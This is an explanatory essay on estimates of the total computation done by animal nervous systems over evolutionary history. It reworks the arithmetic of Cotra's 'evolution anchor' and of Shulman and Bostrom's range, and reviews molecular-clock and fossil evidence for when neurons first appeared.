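# How Much Computing Have All Nervous Systems Done? Estimating the Neural Computation of Evolutionary History

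## What is being counted, and why

The neural computation of evolutionary history is the total amount of information processing that animal nervous systems have done, from the earliest animals with neurons (the cells that carry signals through a nervous system) down to the present. People who estimate it usually give the answer in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the single steps of arithmetic in which engineers measure the work of computers. The best-known figure, about 10^41 FLOP, comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Nobody measured it, and nobody could have, since nearly all the animals concerned died without leaving a trace. The figure is a product of rough factors:

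total FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × average standing population × FLOP/s per animal

The standing population is the number of animals alive at one moment, here averaged over the whole period. FLOP/s per animal is the rate of computing that the estimator credits to the average animal, although animals do not do floating-point arithmetic. Cotra's formula has only two factors, the time elapsed and the computation going on at a given moment. Splitting the computation into a number of animals and a rate for each gives quantities that biologists can check separately.

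The estimate uses the number of animals alive at any one time, so it does not need the number ever born, their lifespans or their generation times. Suppose a patch of soil always holds 1,000 worms and each worm lives ten days. About 36,500 worms will live there over a year, but only 1,000 nervous systems are working at any time, so the year's computation is the same as if 1,000 worms had lived the whole year.

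To calculate the total exactly, one would multiply the population of each kind of animal by its rate at every moment, then add the results over time and across kinds: Σᵢ ∫ Nᵢ(t) rᵢ(t) dt, where Nᵢ is the population of kind i and rᵢ is the rate for one animal of that kind. The short formula gives the same total only if its last factor is an average over every animal at every moment, and such an average can be far from typical. Suppose a pond contains a million worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each and a single fish at 10^10 (the numbers are invented). The fish does as much computing as all the worms together, which raises the average to about 2 × 10^4 FLOP/s, a rate that no animal in the pond has.

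### Totals, rates and powers of ten

Adding 2.5 to 3.1 is one FLOP. A device that does 1,000 such additions per second runs at 1,000 FLOP/s and does 60,000 FLOP in a minute. Two of these devices together do the same 60,000 FLOP in half a minute, which doubles the rate without changing the total. The supercomputer LineShine, in Shenzhen, leads TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) ranking of the world's fastest machines with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It does about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in a day at that speed. To reach 10^41 FLOP, it would have to run for about 1.4 × 10^15 years, roughly a hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

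The exponent in these numbers is the number of zeros after the 1, so 10^6 is 1,000,000. Many of the sources write this as 1e6. To multiply two powers of ten, one adds the exponents, so 10^12 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s each perform 10^17 FLOP every second. A step of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude, so 10^41 is a thousand times 10^38, even though the two look close. The sum of 10^20 and 10^18 is 1.01 × 10^20, which rounds to 10^20 at this level of precision, so a group of animals that contributes a hundredth as much as the leading group can be ignored.

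In older papers, FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give their result as the speed a machine would need to get through a billion years of neural activity in one year. A few paragraphs later they relate the same range to the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past, so readers can easily mistake the rate for a total. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total number of operations is about seven and a half orders of magnitude larger than the figure in FLOPS.

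### What it means to credit an animal with FLOP/s

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down. If it crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical spike travels along the axon, the fibre that leads away from the cell body. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions through which one neuron signals to another. At a typical synapse, the spike triggers the release of a chemical, which drifts across a narrow gap, binds to receptors on the next cell and shifts that cell's voltage. The size of this shift is the synapse's weight, and it changes with the past activity of both neurons. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons, while the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, has 302.

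A computer can imitate much of this with arithmetic. When a spike arrives, the program adds the weight of that synapse to a running sum for the receiving neuron, and when the sum passes the threshold, the program records a new spike. The estimator works out how many operations per second the program needs, usually from the number of synapses and how often they are active, and counts that as the animal's computation.

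The statement that a brain "performs 10^15 FLOP/s" means that a computer doing 10^15 operations a second, with the right software, could reproduce the signalling that matters. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 Open Philanthropy report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, states that its estimates do not assume anything like a FLOP inside the brain. People doing arithmetic with pencil and paper are far slower than these figures, taking minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers, which is a rate below a hundredth of a FLOP/s.

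Carlsmith uses a comparison with bridges to show what we can and cannot learn from this exercise. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge, and the only existing bridge is made of steel. They can sensibly ask how many bricks would be enough to do the steel's job. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to makes much less sense until they say more about what they want to know. The number of bricks that would be enough is also not a minimum, since a better designer might manage with fewer.

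The computing needed to imitate a brain depends heavily on how much detail the imitation must reproduce. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy cites figures for the human brain that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. They span 28 orders of magnitude, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that treats neurons as populations to 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith narrows the range by asking only that the imitation perform the same tasks as the brain, turning the same inputs into the same outputs. By that standard, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed.

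These are judgements, and in 2020 no working simulation supported them, even for the simplest case. Biologists had had a map of the connections between the worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of contexts. This doesn't show that the usual rates are too low, because what's missing may be knowledge of the worm rather than computing power. But the last factor in the formula does depend on a theory of which details matter.

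### Why anyone wanted the total

Interest in this total came from an argument about artificial intelligence. Hans Moravec, David Chalmers and others reasoned that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should be able to do it too. In one version of the argument, which Shulman and Bostrom spell out, engineers run an artificial evolution on computers. That version depends on how much computation natural evolution used. Engineers with better search methods than random mutation might expect to need no more than that, so the total would be an upper bound on the computation they require.

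Cotra's report, a working draft for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses the ceiling. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody could afford it. It bases these estimates on six comparisons with biology, the "biological anchors". The evolution anchor, the highest of the six, sets the requirement near the total computation of all animal brains in evolutionary history.

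According to Epoch AI's summary, the evolution analysis carries 10% of the weight in the report's final forecast. Cotra spent less time on it than on any of the other hypotheses, and remarked that more research could easily improve its inputs. Holden Karnofsky, in a lay summary of the report, *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls the analysis very conservative, because machine learning makes progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. As Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the report's forecast of human-level AI in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. That mistake does not affect the estimate of how much computing nervous systems have done.

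The total may not be a ceiling, because evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, even if intelligence arose on only one in 10^1000 of the planets with life. In that case, an engineer who repeated the same amount of computation should expect to fail. Shulman and Bostrom do find some evidence against the most pessimistic versions of this worry. Octopuses and crows evolved complex learning and tool use separately from us, which suggests that those abilities, at least, did not require extraordinary luck. But octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the comparison doesn't show how hard it was for neurons to evolve, and nothing else on Earth has reached human-level intelligence independently.

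There are also reasons to think the ceiling is much too high. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it favored other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways around them. Cotra adds that the size of a wild population depends on how many animals its surroundings can feed, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would use. Shulman and Bostrom do not estimate how much computation an engineer could save by avoiding such waste, writing that for all they know it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

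### The history, an imitation and a rerun

Much of the confusion around the 10^41 figure comes from the fact that three different things have the same unit.

Nervous systems have produced spikes and sent chemical signals across synapses for as long as they have existed. We could describe the total of this activity without mentioning computers, for instance in neuron-years, where one neuron alive for one year counts as one. But neuron-years give a worm's neuron the same weight as a human one, though the human neuron has many more synapses. Converting the activity into FLOP is an attempt to account for such differences.

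Another quantity is the number of operations a computer would need to imitate those nervous systems. It depends on how closely the computer must imitate them and on the programmer's skill. If someone finds a way to capture a synaptic event with one operation instead of a hundred, the number required falls by a factor of a hundred, even though the nervous systems' own activity hasn't changed. Estimates of the neural computation of evolutionary history take their FLOP/s figures from this quantity. That is fine as long as they state how they convert neural activity to FLOP/s and use the same conversion for every animal.

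The last quantity is the computation needed to rerun evolution and produce intelligence. A rerun could take much less computation than imitating every past nervous system in full, because of the waste just described. It could also take more, because neurons respond to stimuli and somebody would have to compute the world that supplies those stimuli, as Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022).

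Cotra moves between all of these within three pages. Cotra defines the anchor as the computation "performed in all animal brains", which is the history. The list of possible omissions includes the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals with very few neurons, which is a worry about imitation. The baseline is a simulation of natural selection that starts from a randomly connected net of a few dozen neurons, which is a rerun. The mixing is fairly understandable, because a forecaster who wants an upper limit on the computation AI would require cares about the rerun and uses the history as a stand-in for it.

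But an objection to one need not apply to the others. Sempere's point about the environment, if correct, weakens the case for using 10^41 as a ceiling but doesn't affect it as an estimate of what nervous systems have done. Evidence that neurons are older than Cotra supposed, or that the soil holds fewer worms, would change the estimate of the history directly. The three-factor formula describes this history, and fossils, soil samples and recordings from living neurons can tell us something about it.

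## The published totals, step by step

Three well-known texts give figures for this history, but they contain only two calculations. Shulman and Bostrom did the first in 2012, and Bostrom reprinted it with light edits in *Superintelligence* (2014). Cotra did the second in 2020. Cotra's figure of 10^41 is a total, while the older range of 10^31 to 10^44 is the computing speed needed to replay the history in one year, so the two estimates don't necessarily agree just because 10^41 falls within that range.

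### Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons

Shulman and Bostrom asked whether engineers could soon breed an intelligent program with a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm generates many variants of a design, scores them, and makes the next round from the best scorers. The scoring usually takes most of the computing. To score a candidate mind, the computer would plausibly have to simulate how its brain develops, learns and thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals.

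They began with insects, which they took to dominate the mass of animal life on land, and put the number alive at 10^19, a figure from a 1952 publication. Insect brains vary a lot in size. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom gave every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly, deliberately erring on the high side:

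10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons each = 10^24 neurons

They then multiplied by ten to cover copepods (small aquatic crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and the rest, which gives 10^25. They offer no calculation for this factor. Before agriculture, humans had less than a ten-millionth of the total, since there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each.

The amount of computation needed to simulate one neuron is far less certain. An "extremely simple" model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates how currents of ions through the membrane produce a spike, needs 1.2 million. Some models divide a neuron's branches into many compartments, each with its own voltage, which adds another three or four orders of magnitude. A program can instead treat a whole group of neurons as one unit, which takes two or three orders of magnitude less computation than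 the simple model, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

Finally, Shulman and Bostrom imagined replaying a billion years of this activity in a single year. (They note that nervous systems are younger than that.) The computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, so its speed would be

10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

To get the total, we multiply this speed by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in the year that the computer runs. The choice of one year then drops out, because a ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed. These are the results for each kind of model:

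| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Extremely simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

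### An error at the lower end

The table's upper figure, 10^44 FLOPS, matches the one Shulman and Bostrom printed. Its lower figure, calculated from their own inputs, is 10^34 FLOPS, a thousand times higher than the 10^31 they printed. Converted to totals, the printed range is about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, but the lower end should be about 3 × 10^41 based on their inputs.

Perhaps the lower end of the printed range is based on the "few thousand" neurons that most small insects may have. With 3,000 neurons per insect and the factor of ten for other animals, the result is 3 × 10^32 FLOPS. Dropping the factor of ten as well gives 3 × 10^31, which is close enough to the printed figure to count as a match. But this reading contradicts the sentence that gives the range, which specifies 10^25 neurons.

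A model with even less computation per neuron could also explain the range, but none of the listed models has a low enough figure. To reach 10^31 with 10^25 neurons, each neuron could perform only a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or about one arithmetic step every 17 minutes.

A simple mistake seems more likely. Multiplying 10^25 neurons by the speed-up of 10^9 gives 10^34, and taking off three orders of magnitude for the group models gives exactly 10^31. But this calculation omits the simple model's 1,000 FLOP/s, the figure that the three orders should reduce. This explanation is a guess, since Shulman and Bostrom don't show their working.

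The correction strengthens their argument that even a century of continued Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not bring the fastest computer up to their range. The fastest at the time was Japan's K computer, at 10^16 FLOPS. They assumed growth of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, or about 15 orders in a century. At that pace, a successor to the K computer would reach about 8 × 10^30 FLOPS after a century, which is just short of the printed lower end but only about a thousandth of 10^34.

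### The reprint in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book presents the calculation in a box about what it would take to recapitulate evolution. Bostrom kept every input, from the 10^19 insects to the billion years, and the range's lower end of 10^31. He made the example of extreme luck milder, with intelligence arising on one planet in 10^30 instead of one in 10^1000. He also removed the phrase linking the range to the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past, so the book presents the range only as a speed.

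The box also has a newer supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, at 3.39 × 10^16 FLOPS. Bostrom kept the sentence about Moore's law, but this update makes it false, because a century at the stated pace would take Tianhe-2 to nearly 3 × 10^31 FLOPS, above the printed lower end. The sentence would still be true if the lower end were the 10^34 that the inputs give.

Some readers saw that the range only makes sense if the length of the run is also given. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano restated it as "1E30 to 1E40 FLOPSyears". The bounds are loose, but the unit is right. A FLOPS-year is one FLOPS kept up for a year, or about 3 × 10^7 FLOP. Christiano guessed that a successful replay of evolution might be worth around $500 billion, enough to buy about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year. That comes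 to 10^20 FLOPS-years, which is 10 to 20 orders of magnitude short of his range.

Another participant, leplen, objected that the range covers only neurons, although the box describes scoring candidates as the part that requires the most computation. This is partly right. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons because they expect the scoring to consist largely of simulating brains, but they leave out the bodies and surroundings in which those brains would be tested, as they acknowledge in their 2012 paper.

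### Cotra's 10^21 worms

Sempere quotes Cotra's calculation from the 2020 report in full in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Cotra dates the first nervous systems to about when animals split from other complex life, because nearly all animals have neurons of some form. Timetree.org, which collects estimates of when groups of organisms diverged, put that split at about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16.

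Cotra isn't consistent about the date. A few lines later, the same passage refers to roughly a billion years of evolution, and in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Cotra said 1.2 billion. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) equates a billion years with 10^16 seconds, though a billion years is 3.15 × 10^16 seconds. None of this changes the total much. With the other inputs unchanged, Cotra's three dates give totals of 1.9, 3.2 and 3.8 × 10^41 FLOP.

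For the number of animals, Cotra used a blog post that estimates how many creatures of various kinds are alive today. It gives 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes, and Cotra took the middle of that range. Each nematode gets 10,000 FLOP/s. The sum is then

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra justifies using only nematodes by comparing them with the other extreme, human brains. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the seven billion people alive today would perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, almost as much as the nematodes' 10^25. But there were far fewer people in the past, and Cotra thinks the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. If we use Shulman and Bostrom's limit of 10^7 people before agriculture, humans then performed less than 10^22 FLOP per second, under a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Cotra concludes that the average animal over the whole period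 (the report calls it the "average ancestor", though most nematodes have no human descendants) was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode.

The comparison covers only the two ends of the scale. Cotra notes that the nematode figure leaves out other animals with equally small nervous systems, and the passage has no separate sum for insects or fish, which lie in between. An insect population like the one Shulman and Bostrom assumed could matter a good deal, depending on the rate assigned to each insect.

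In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report for comment, Cotra warned that the "quantitative estimates are very much in flux" and that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well". Most of the effort up to then had gone into the structure of the forecast.

### Where the two calculations differ

Cotra assigns a computation rate to each animal, while Shulman and Bostrom assign one to each neuron. To compare the two, we can divide Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s by the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, which gives about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. The last column of the table shows how many times larger Shulman and Bostrom's figure is.

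| Input | Shulman and Bostrom, and *Superintelligence* | Cotra | Older figure ÷ Cotra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10^9 years, or 3.15 × 10^16 s | 10^16 s | 3 |
| Animals alive at one time | 10^19 insects, then ten times the neurons to cover other animals | 10^21 nematodes | |
| Neurons per animal | 10^5 | about 300 | |
| Neurons alive at one time | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | 33 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 33 | 0.03 to 4 × 10^8 |
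| FLOP/s for all animals | 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^35 | 10^25 | 1 to 1.2 × 10^10 |
| Total FLOP, from the stated inputs | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 | 10^41 | 3 to 4 × 10^10 |

At the lower end, both calculations give a rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for the whole animal kingdom, and the totals differ only because one uses a longer time. The rates match by coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom assume 33 times as many neurons as Cotra, but in their model with the least computation per neuron, each neuron does 1/33 as much. The match therefore shouldn't make anyone more confident in 10^41.

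At the upper end, the older total is more than ten orders of magnitude above Cotra's. The length of time accounts for half an order of magnitude of this, the number of neurons for one and a half, and the computation needed to simulate each neuron for the other eight and a half. If Shulman and Bostrom had used Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per neuron, their total would have been about 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's. Their range is wide almost entirely because it is uncertain how much detail a simulation of a neuron needs, so counting animals more carefully would not narrow it.

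The estimates also differ in method, which the table doesn't show. Shulman and Bostrom assign the same amount of computation to every neuron in every animal. Cotra's figure for the human brain is based on synapses instead. Cotra told Filan that each synapse does the equivalent of 1 to 10 floating-point operations when it fires, which happens about once a second, and that the brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. This works out at up to 10^4 FLOP/s for a human neuron, about 300 times the rate for a nematode's. If nervous systems compute mostly at the synapses, using a single rate for all neurons will overstate the share of simple animals or understate that of complex ones.

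Shulman and Bostrom listed how much computation various simulations would take, without trying to give a best estimate of the history. The most detailed simulations go well beyond what most people would call the brain's computation. At the low end, one operation per second is very little for a cell that may receive signals at many synapses. Shulman and Bostrom's simple single-neuron model may be the most natural one to compare with Cotra's figure. Its total, 3 × 10^44 FLOP, is about 3,000 times higher, but it relies on giving all 10^19 insects fruit-fly brains, an assumption they chose because it was high.

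### How forecasters used the figure

Cotra explained the evolution anchor to Filan by starting with another of the six anchors, the lifetime anchor. A human brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, and that might be enough to train an AI if programmers could write down the procedure by which a baby learns. But evolution had to search through a great many possible minds to find that procedure, and programmers might have to repeat the search. The evolution anchor adds the computation for that search, which is about 10^17 times the lifetime figure.

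In the report, 10^41 FLOP is the requirement with 2020 algorithms. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two to three years until it reached 0.001% of its 2020 level. For the evolution anchor, that floor is 10^36 FLOP, which would take 33 to 50 years to reach at that pace.

The forecast gives this anchor a 10% weight. Epoch AI lists the other weights as 65% for three anchors that start from an AI model about as large as the human brain and extrapolate how much training it would need, 10% for one based on the size of the human genome, and 5% for the lifetime anchor. The last 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The highest median after evolution's is 10^37, for a brain-sized model that must act for a long time before getting any feedback.

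Cotra called setting these weights the most subjective part of the exercise. Cotra first gave every anchor the same weight, which produced much the same median forecast as the final version but a noticeably different chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. Cotra then lowered the weights of the lifetime and genome anchors because they would require machine learning to work very differently from how it had worked so far. Most of the criticism Cotra received was about the weights, and some of it came from people who thought that nothing smaller than the evolution anchor would be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt report that another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, wanted to cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

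Ahuja and Schmidt call the evolution anchor a "soft upper bound". It's "soft" because human methods could be less efficient than natural selection and because the total leaves things out. One reader, commenting on the EA Forum copy of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, was uneasy about people using the figure as an actual upper bound, but didn't know how often this happened.

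The most obvious omission is the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate it but gave up after about twenty hours. They decided that an estimate for the smallest world in which intelligence might evolve would rest on speculation about what could have been enough, rather than on what evolution did. They did collect other people's estimates. The lowest would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to run the video game Minecraft for 10^16 seconds at Sempere's figure of about 500 billion FLOP/s, which is negligible next to 10^41. The highest, for a simulation of the Earth's molecules, would add 10^60 FLOP.

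Cotra's nematodes use 10^4 FLOP/s each, so simulating their environment would double the total only if it took another 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. One Minecraft world shared among 10^21 worms gives each of them less than a billionth of a FLOP/s, too little to simulate much of anything. But even 10^4 FLOP/s wouldn't go far in simulating the water, bacteria and soil grains around a real worm, so an environment that was at all realistic could take more computation than the brains. Sempere agreed that the extra computation could be similar to that of the brains or much greater. Shulman and Bostrom thought the environment didn't have to be realistic, and expected one designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature.

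### The figure in 2026

In February 2026, Scott Alexander looked back at the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and gave the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure of 10^41. He describes it as the number of calculations in all the brains of all animals throughout evolutionary history, which is the same quantity Cotra estimated. Alexander doesn't derive the higher number, so it isn't a new estimate of neural computation. Ahuja and Schmidt's list of criticisms includes an estimate of 10^45 by Ege Erdil, but it is based on the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, not on brains. Alexander may have mixed up the two estimates, or the 45 may be a slip.

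Alexander also jokes that the anchor "assumed away all animals other than nematodes as a rounding error", and adds that this is true. This fairly describes Cotra's final multiplication. But in Cotra's own comparison, the people alive today do 70% as much computing as the nematodes. Their share becomes negligible only when we average over hundreds of millions of years in which there were no people.

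More importantly, Alexander argues in the review that the evolution anchor made little difference to the forecast. He writes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that removing everything except a brain-sized model trained on tasks that take hours or days would barely change the result. An error of a factor of a hundred in the 10^41 figure would therefore have changed Cotra's dates very little, which may be why so few people checked the inputs.

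The total is still far larger than the computation used to train any AI model. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Alexander cites Epoch data in which the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold a year. If the largest runs have kept to this pace since PaLM, they should now take nearly 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP is 14 orders of magnitude below Cotra's total, and the world's nematodes do as much in less than two minutes at Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s. The projection could easily be several times too high or too low for any particular model, but only a very large error would matter for this comparison.

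If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in another 25 years. Better algorithms could shorten the wait. According to the same Epoch data, algorithms become three times as efficient every year, much faster than Cotra assumed. If this applied to the evolution anchor, six years of progress would already have cut the requirement to about 10^38 FLOP. But the gains come from training neural networks by current methods, and nobody has shown that they apply to a search that resembles natural selection.

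Models trained with a tiny fraction of this computation have become very capable. Alexander notes that they can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and are increasingly able to do tasks that take hours. This suggests that 10^41 FLOP is much too high as a ceiling on what AI developers need, though it isn't evidence of how much computing the worms did.

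## When the first neurons appeared

The time factor in the formula starts with the first animal that had neurons. Neurons are soft and hardly ever fossilise, so nobody can date the oldest one directly. Biologists instead estimate when the main branches of the animal family tree separated, then try to determine which of the ancestors at those splits had neurons. Cotra skipped both steps and inferred that neurons are about as old as the split between animals and other complex life.

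### Molecular clocks

When a population splits in two, the genes of each half keep changing separately. If the changes build up at a known rate, the differences between two living species show how long ago their last common ancestor lived. Biologists call this method a molecular clock. In *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals*, dos Reis, Thawornwattana and colleagues (2015) applied it to 203 proteins, compared at 38,577 positions. They started from a rough guess of 5 × 10^-10 changes per position per year. At that rate, two lineages that separated 600 million years ago would each have gone through 0.3 changes per position, for a total of 0.6 between them.

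But the proteins give only the product of rate and time, so twice the rate over half the time also gives 0.6. The rate also varies widely. In one of the models that dos Reis and colleagues fitted, rates in different lineages can spread over a hundredfold range in 500 million years. Modern clocks therefore let the rate vary from branch to branch, and researchers use fossils to limit the dates of some of the forks.

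A fossil gives a minimum age, since a group must be at least as old as its oldest known member. A maximum age is harder to set. Researchers usually choose an older deposit that preserved soft organisms well but contains no animals, and assume that animals had probably not evolved when it formed. Much of the disagreement below comes from the choice of deposit.

The table gives dates, in millions of years ago, from two later studies, *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) and *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026). The last column is for Eumetazoa, the group that includes cnidarians (jellyfish, corals and sea anemones) and bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side, such as worms, insects and people).

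| Study | Last common ancestor of all living animals | Eumetazoa |
|---|---|---|
| dos Reis and colleagues | 833–650 | 746–626 |
| Carlisle and colleagues | 613–593 | 591–578 |
| Lole Durbin and colleagues | about 800–700 | about 745–709 (central estimates) |

### What the fossils show

The oldest definite animal fossils are about 574 million years old, from the Ediacaran period (635 to 538 million years ago). They include *Charnia*, a frond-like organism from Newfoundland. According to Carlisle and colleagues, recent work suggests that it may have been able to sense and contract but had no muscles or nervous system. *Auroralumina*, a cnidarian about 561 million years old, is better evidence of neurons, because living cnidarians have neurons and almost certainly inherited them from the ancestor they share with bilaterians.

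Trace fossils, the marks that animals left in sediment, are harder to interpret. Some burrows may be 565 million years old, but palaeontologists disagree about what kind of animal made them. Movement alone doesn't prove that an animal had neurons. Placozoans, flat sea animals about a millimetre across, have no neurons but glide over surfaces by beating tiny hairs. Later Ediacaran traces are stronger evidence of neurons, because they seem to come from animals that pushed themselves along with waves of muscle contraction.

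A recent find adds a second group with neurons. *Edrathina obditchia, an Ediacaran stem-group ctenophore from the Fermeuse Formation of Newfoundland* (McIlroy 2026) describes a soft-bodied animal from about 551 million years ago as a probable early relative of the comb jellies, transparent predators that swim with rows of beating hairs. If so, it is about ten million years older than the Cambrian fossils it most resembles. It is younger than *Auroralumina*, so the fossils still date the first neurons to 560 million years ago or a little earlier.

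### Why clocks and fossils disagree

Some gap between molecular-clock dates and fossil dates is unavoidable, because genes start to diverge before bodies look any different, and the bodies then have to fossilise. The clock of dos Reis and colleagues puts the split between nematodes and arthropods (insects, crustaceans and their relatives) at 610 to 557 million years ago, but the oldest known fossil nematodes, from the Rhynie Chert in Scotland, are only about 400 million years old. If the clock is right, at least 150 million years of history are missing from the fossil record of nematodes, the animals that dominate Cotra's estimate. Dos Reis and colleagues also point out that rising seas and tectonic activity early in the Cambrian destroyed many of the older rock layers.

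This doesn't explain why the clocks disagree with each other. Carlisle and colleagues got young dates mainly because they chose young maximum ages. For animals as a whole they used the Lantian biota, a Chinese deposit about 602 million years old with many well-preserved algae and no definite animals. Allowing for error in its date, they set the maximum at 609 million years and left a small chance that animals were older. The minimum, from *Charnia*, was 573.5 million years. With limits this tight, the estimate could hardly have been far from 600 million years.

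For Eumetazoa and bilaterians, they took the maximum from another Chinese deposit, the Weng'an biota, where phosphate minerals preserved microscopic fossils about 587 million years ago. Lole Durbin and colleagues tested this reasoning on the Kheseen biota in Mongolia, which has the same kind of preservation, many of the same species, and no definite animals either. But it formed between 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. Animals could therefore have been alive at the time of Weng'an without being preserved there. The Miaohe biota, from about 551 million years ago, raises the same doubt about Lantian, since it too is full of algae and has no certain animals.

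They then ran the clock with different maximum ages. Moving the maximum back by 240 million years moved the estimated origin of animals back by 200 million. With the same genetic data, the stated error was ±94 million years for the oldest maximum ages and ±3 million for the youngest. The narrow ranges in the 2024 study are therefore weak evidence that animals are that young.

The older dates have a similar weakness, because they also depend on deposits without animal fossils, roughly 830 to 750 million years old. Lole Durbin and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest allowing a 30% chance that a maximum age based on such deposits is wrong, instead of the usual 2.5%. They also argue from the chemical remains of what seem to be sponges, in rocks about 650 million years old. Carlisle and colleagues doubted that evidence, but the later paper by Lole Durbin and colleagues describes an emerging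 consensus in its favour.

One of their tests set a maximum age without relying on a deposit that lacks animals. It used a limit of about 2.3 billion years ago, before which the air had too little oxygen for any animal. The clock still gave an age of 814 million years, plus or minus 90 million. Animals could well be 200 million years older than Cotra's source suggests, but an age of a billion years is probably too high.

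### Animals without neurons

Cotra is right that nearly all animals have neurons, if we count by species. But we can't infer from this whether their common ancestor had them without knowing where the species that lack neurons are in the family tree. Two of the five main branches, the sponges and the placozoans, have no neurons. The other three are comb jellies, cnidarians and bilaterians.

The inference has another gap because the split between animals and their single-celled relatives came before the last common ancestor of living animals, perhaps long before. Even if that ancestor had neurons, its own ancestors may have lived without them for a long time after the split.

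If sponges branched off first, the simplest history is that the earliest animals had no neurons, neurons evolved once in the lineage leading to the other four groups, and placozoans later lost them. If comb jellies branched off first, either the common ancestor of all animals had neurons and sponges and placozoans both lost them, or neurons evolved twice, once in comb jellies and once in the lineage leading to cnidarians and bilaterians. Neurons could also have evolved twice if sponges branched off first, but nothing about that branching order suggests it.

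Biologists have argued over which animal group branched off first since 2008, when a study led by Casey Dunn unexpectedly pointed to comb jellies. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* explains that the question is difficult because the first two branchings may have been less than five million years apart. Few genetic changes could have built up in that time, and about 600 million years of later changes have obscured them.

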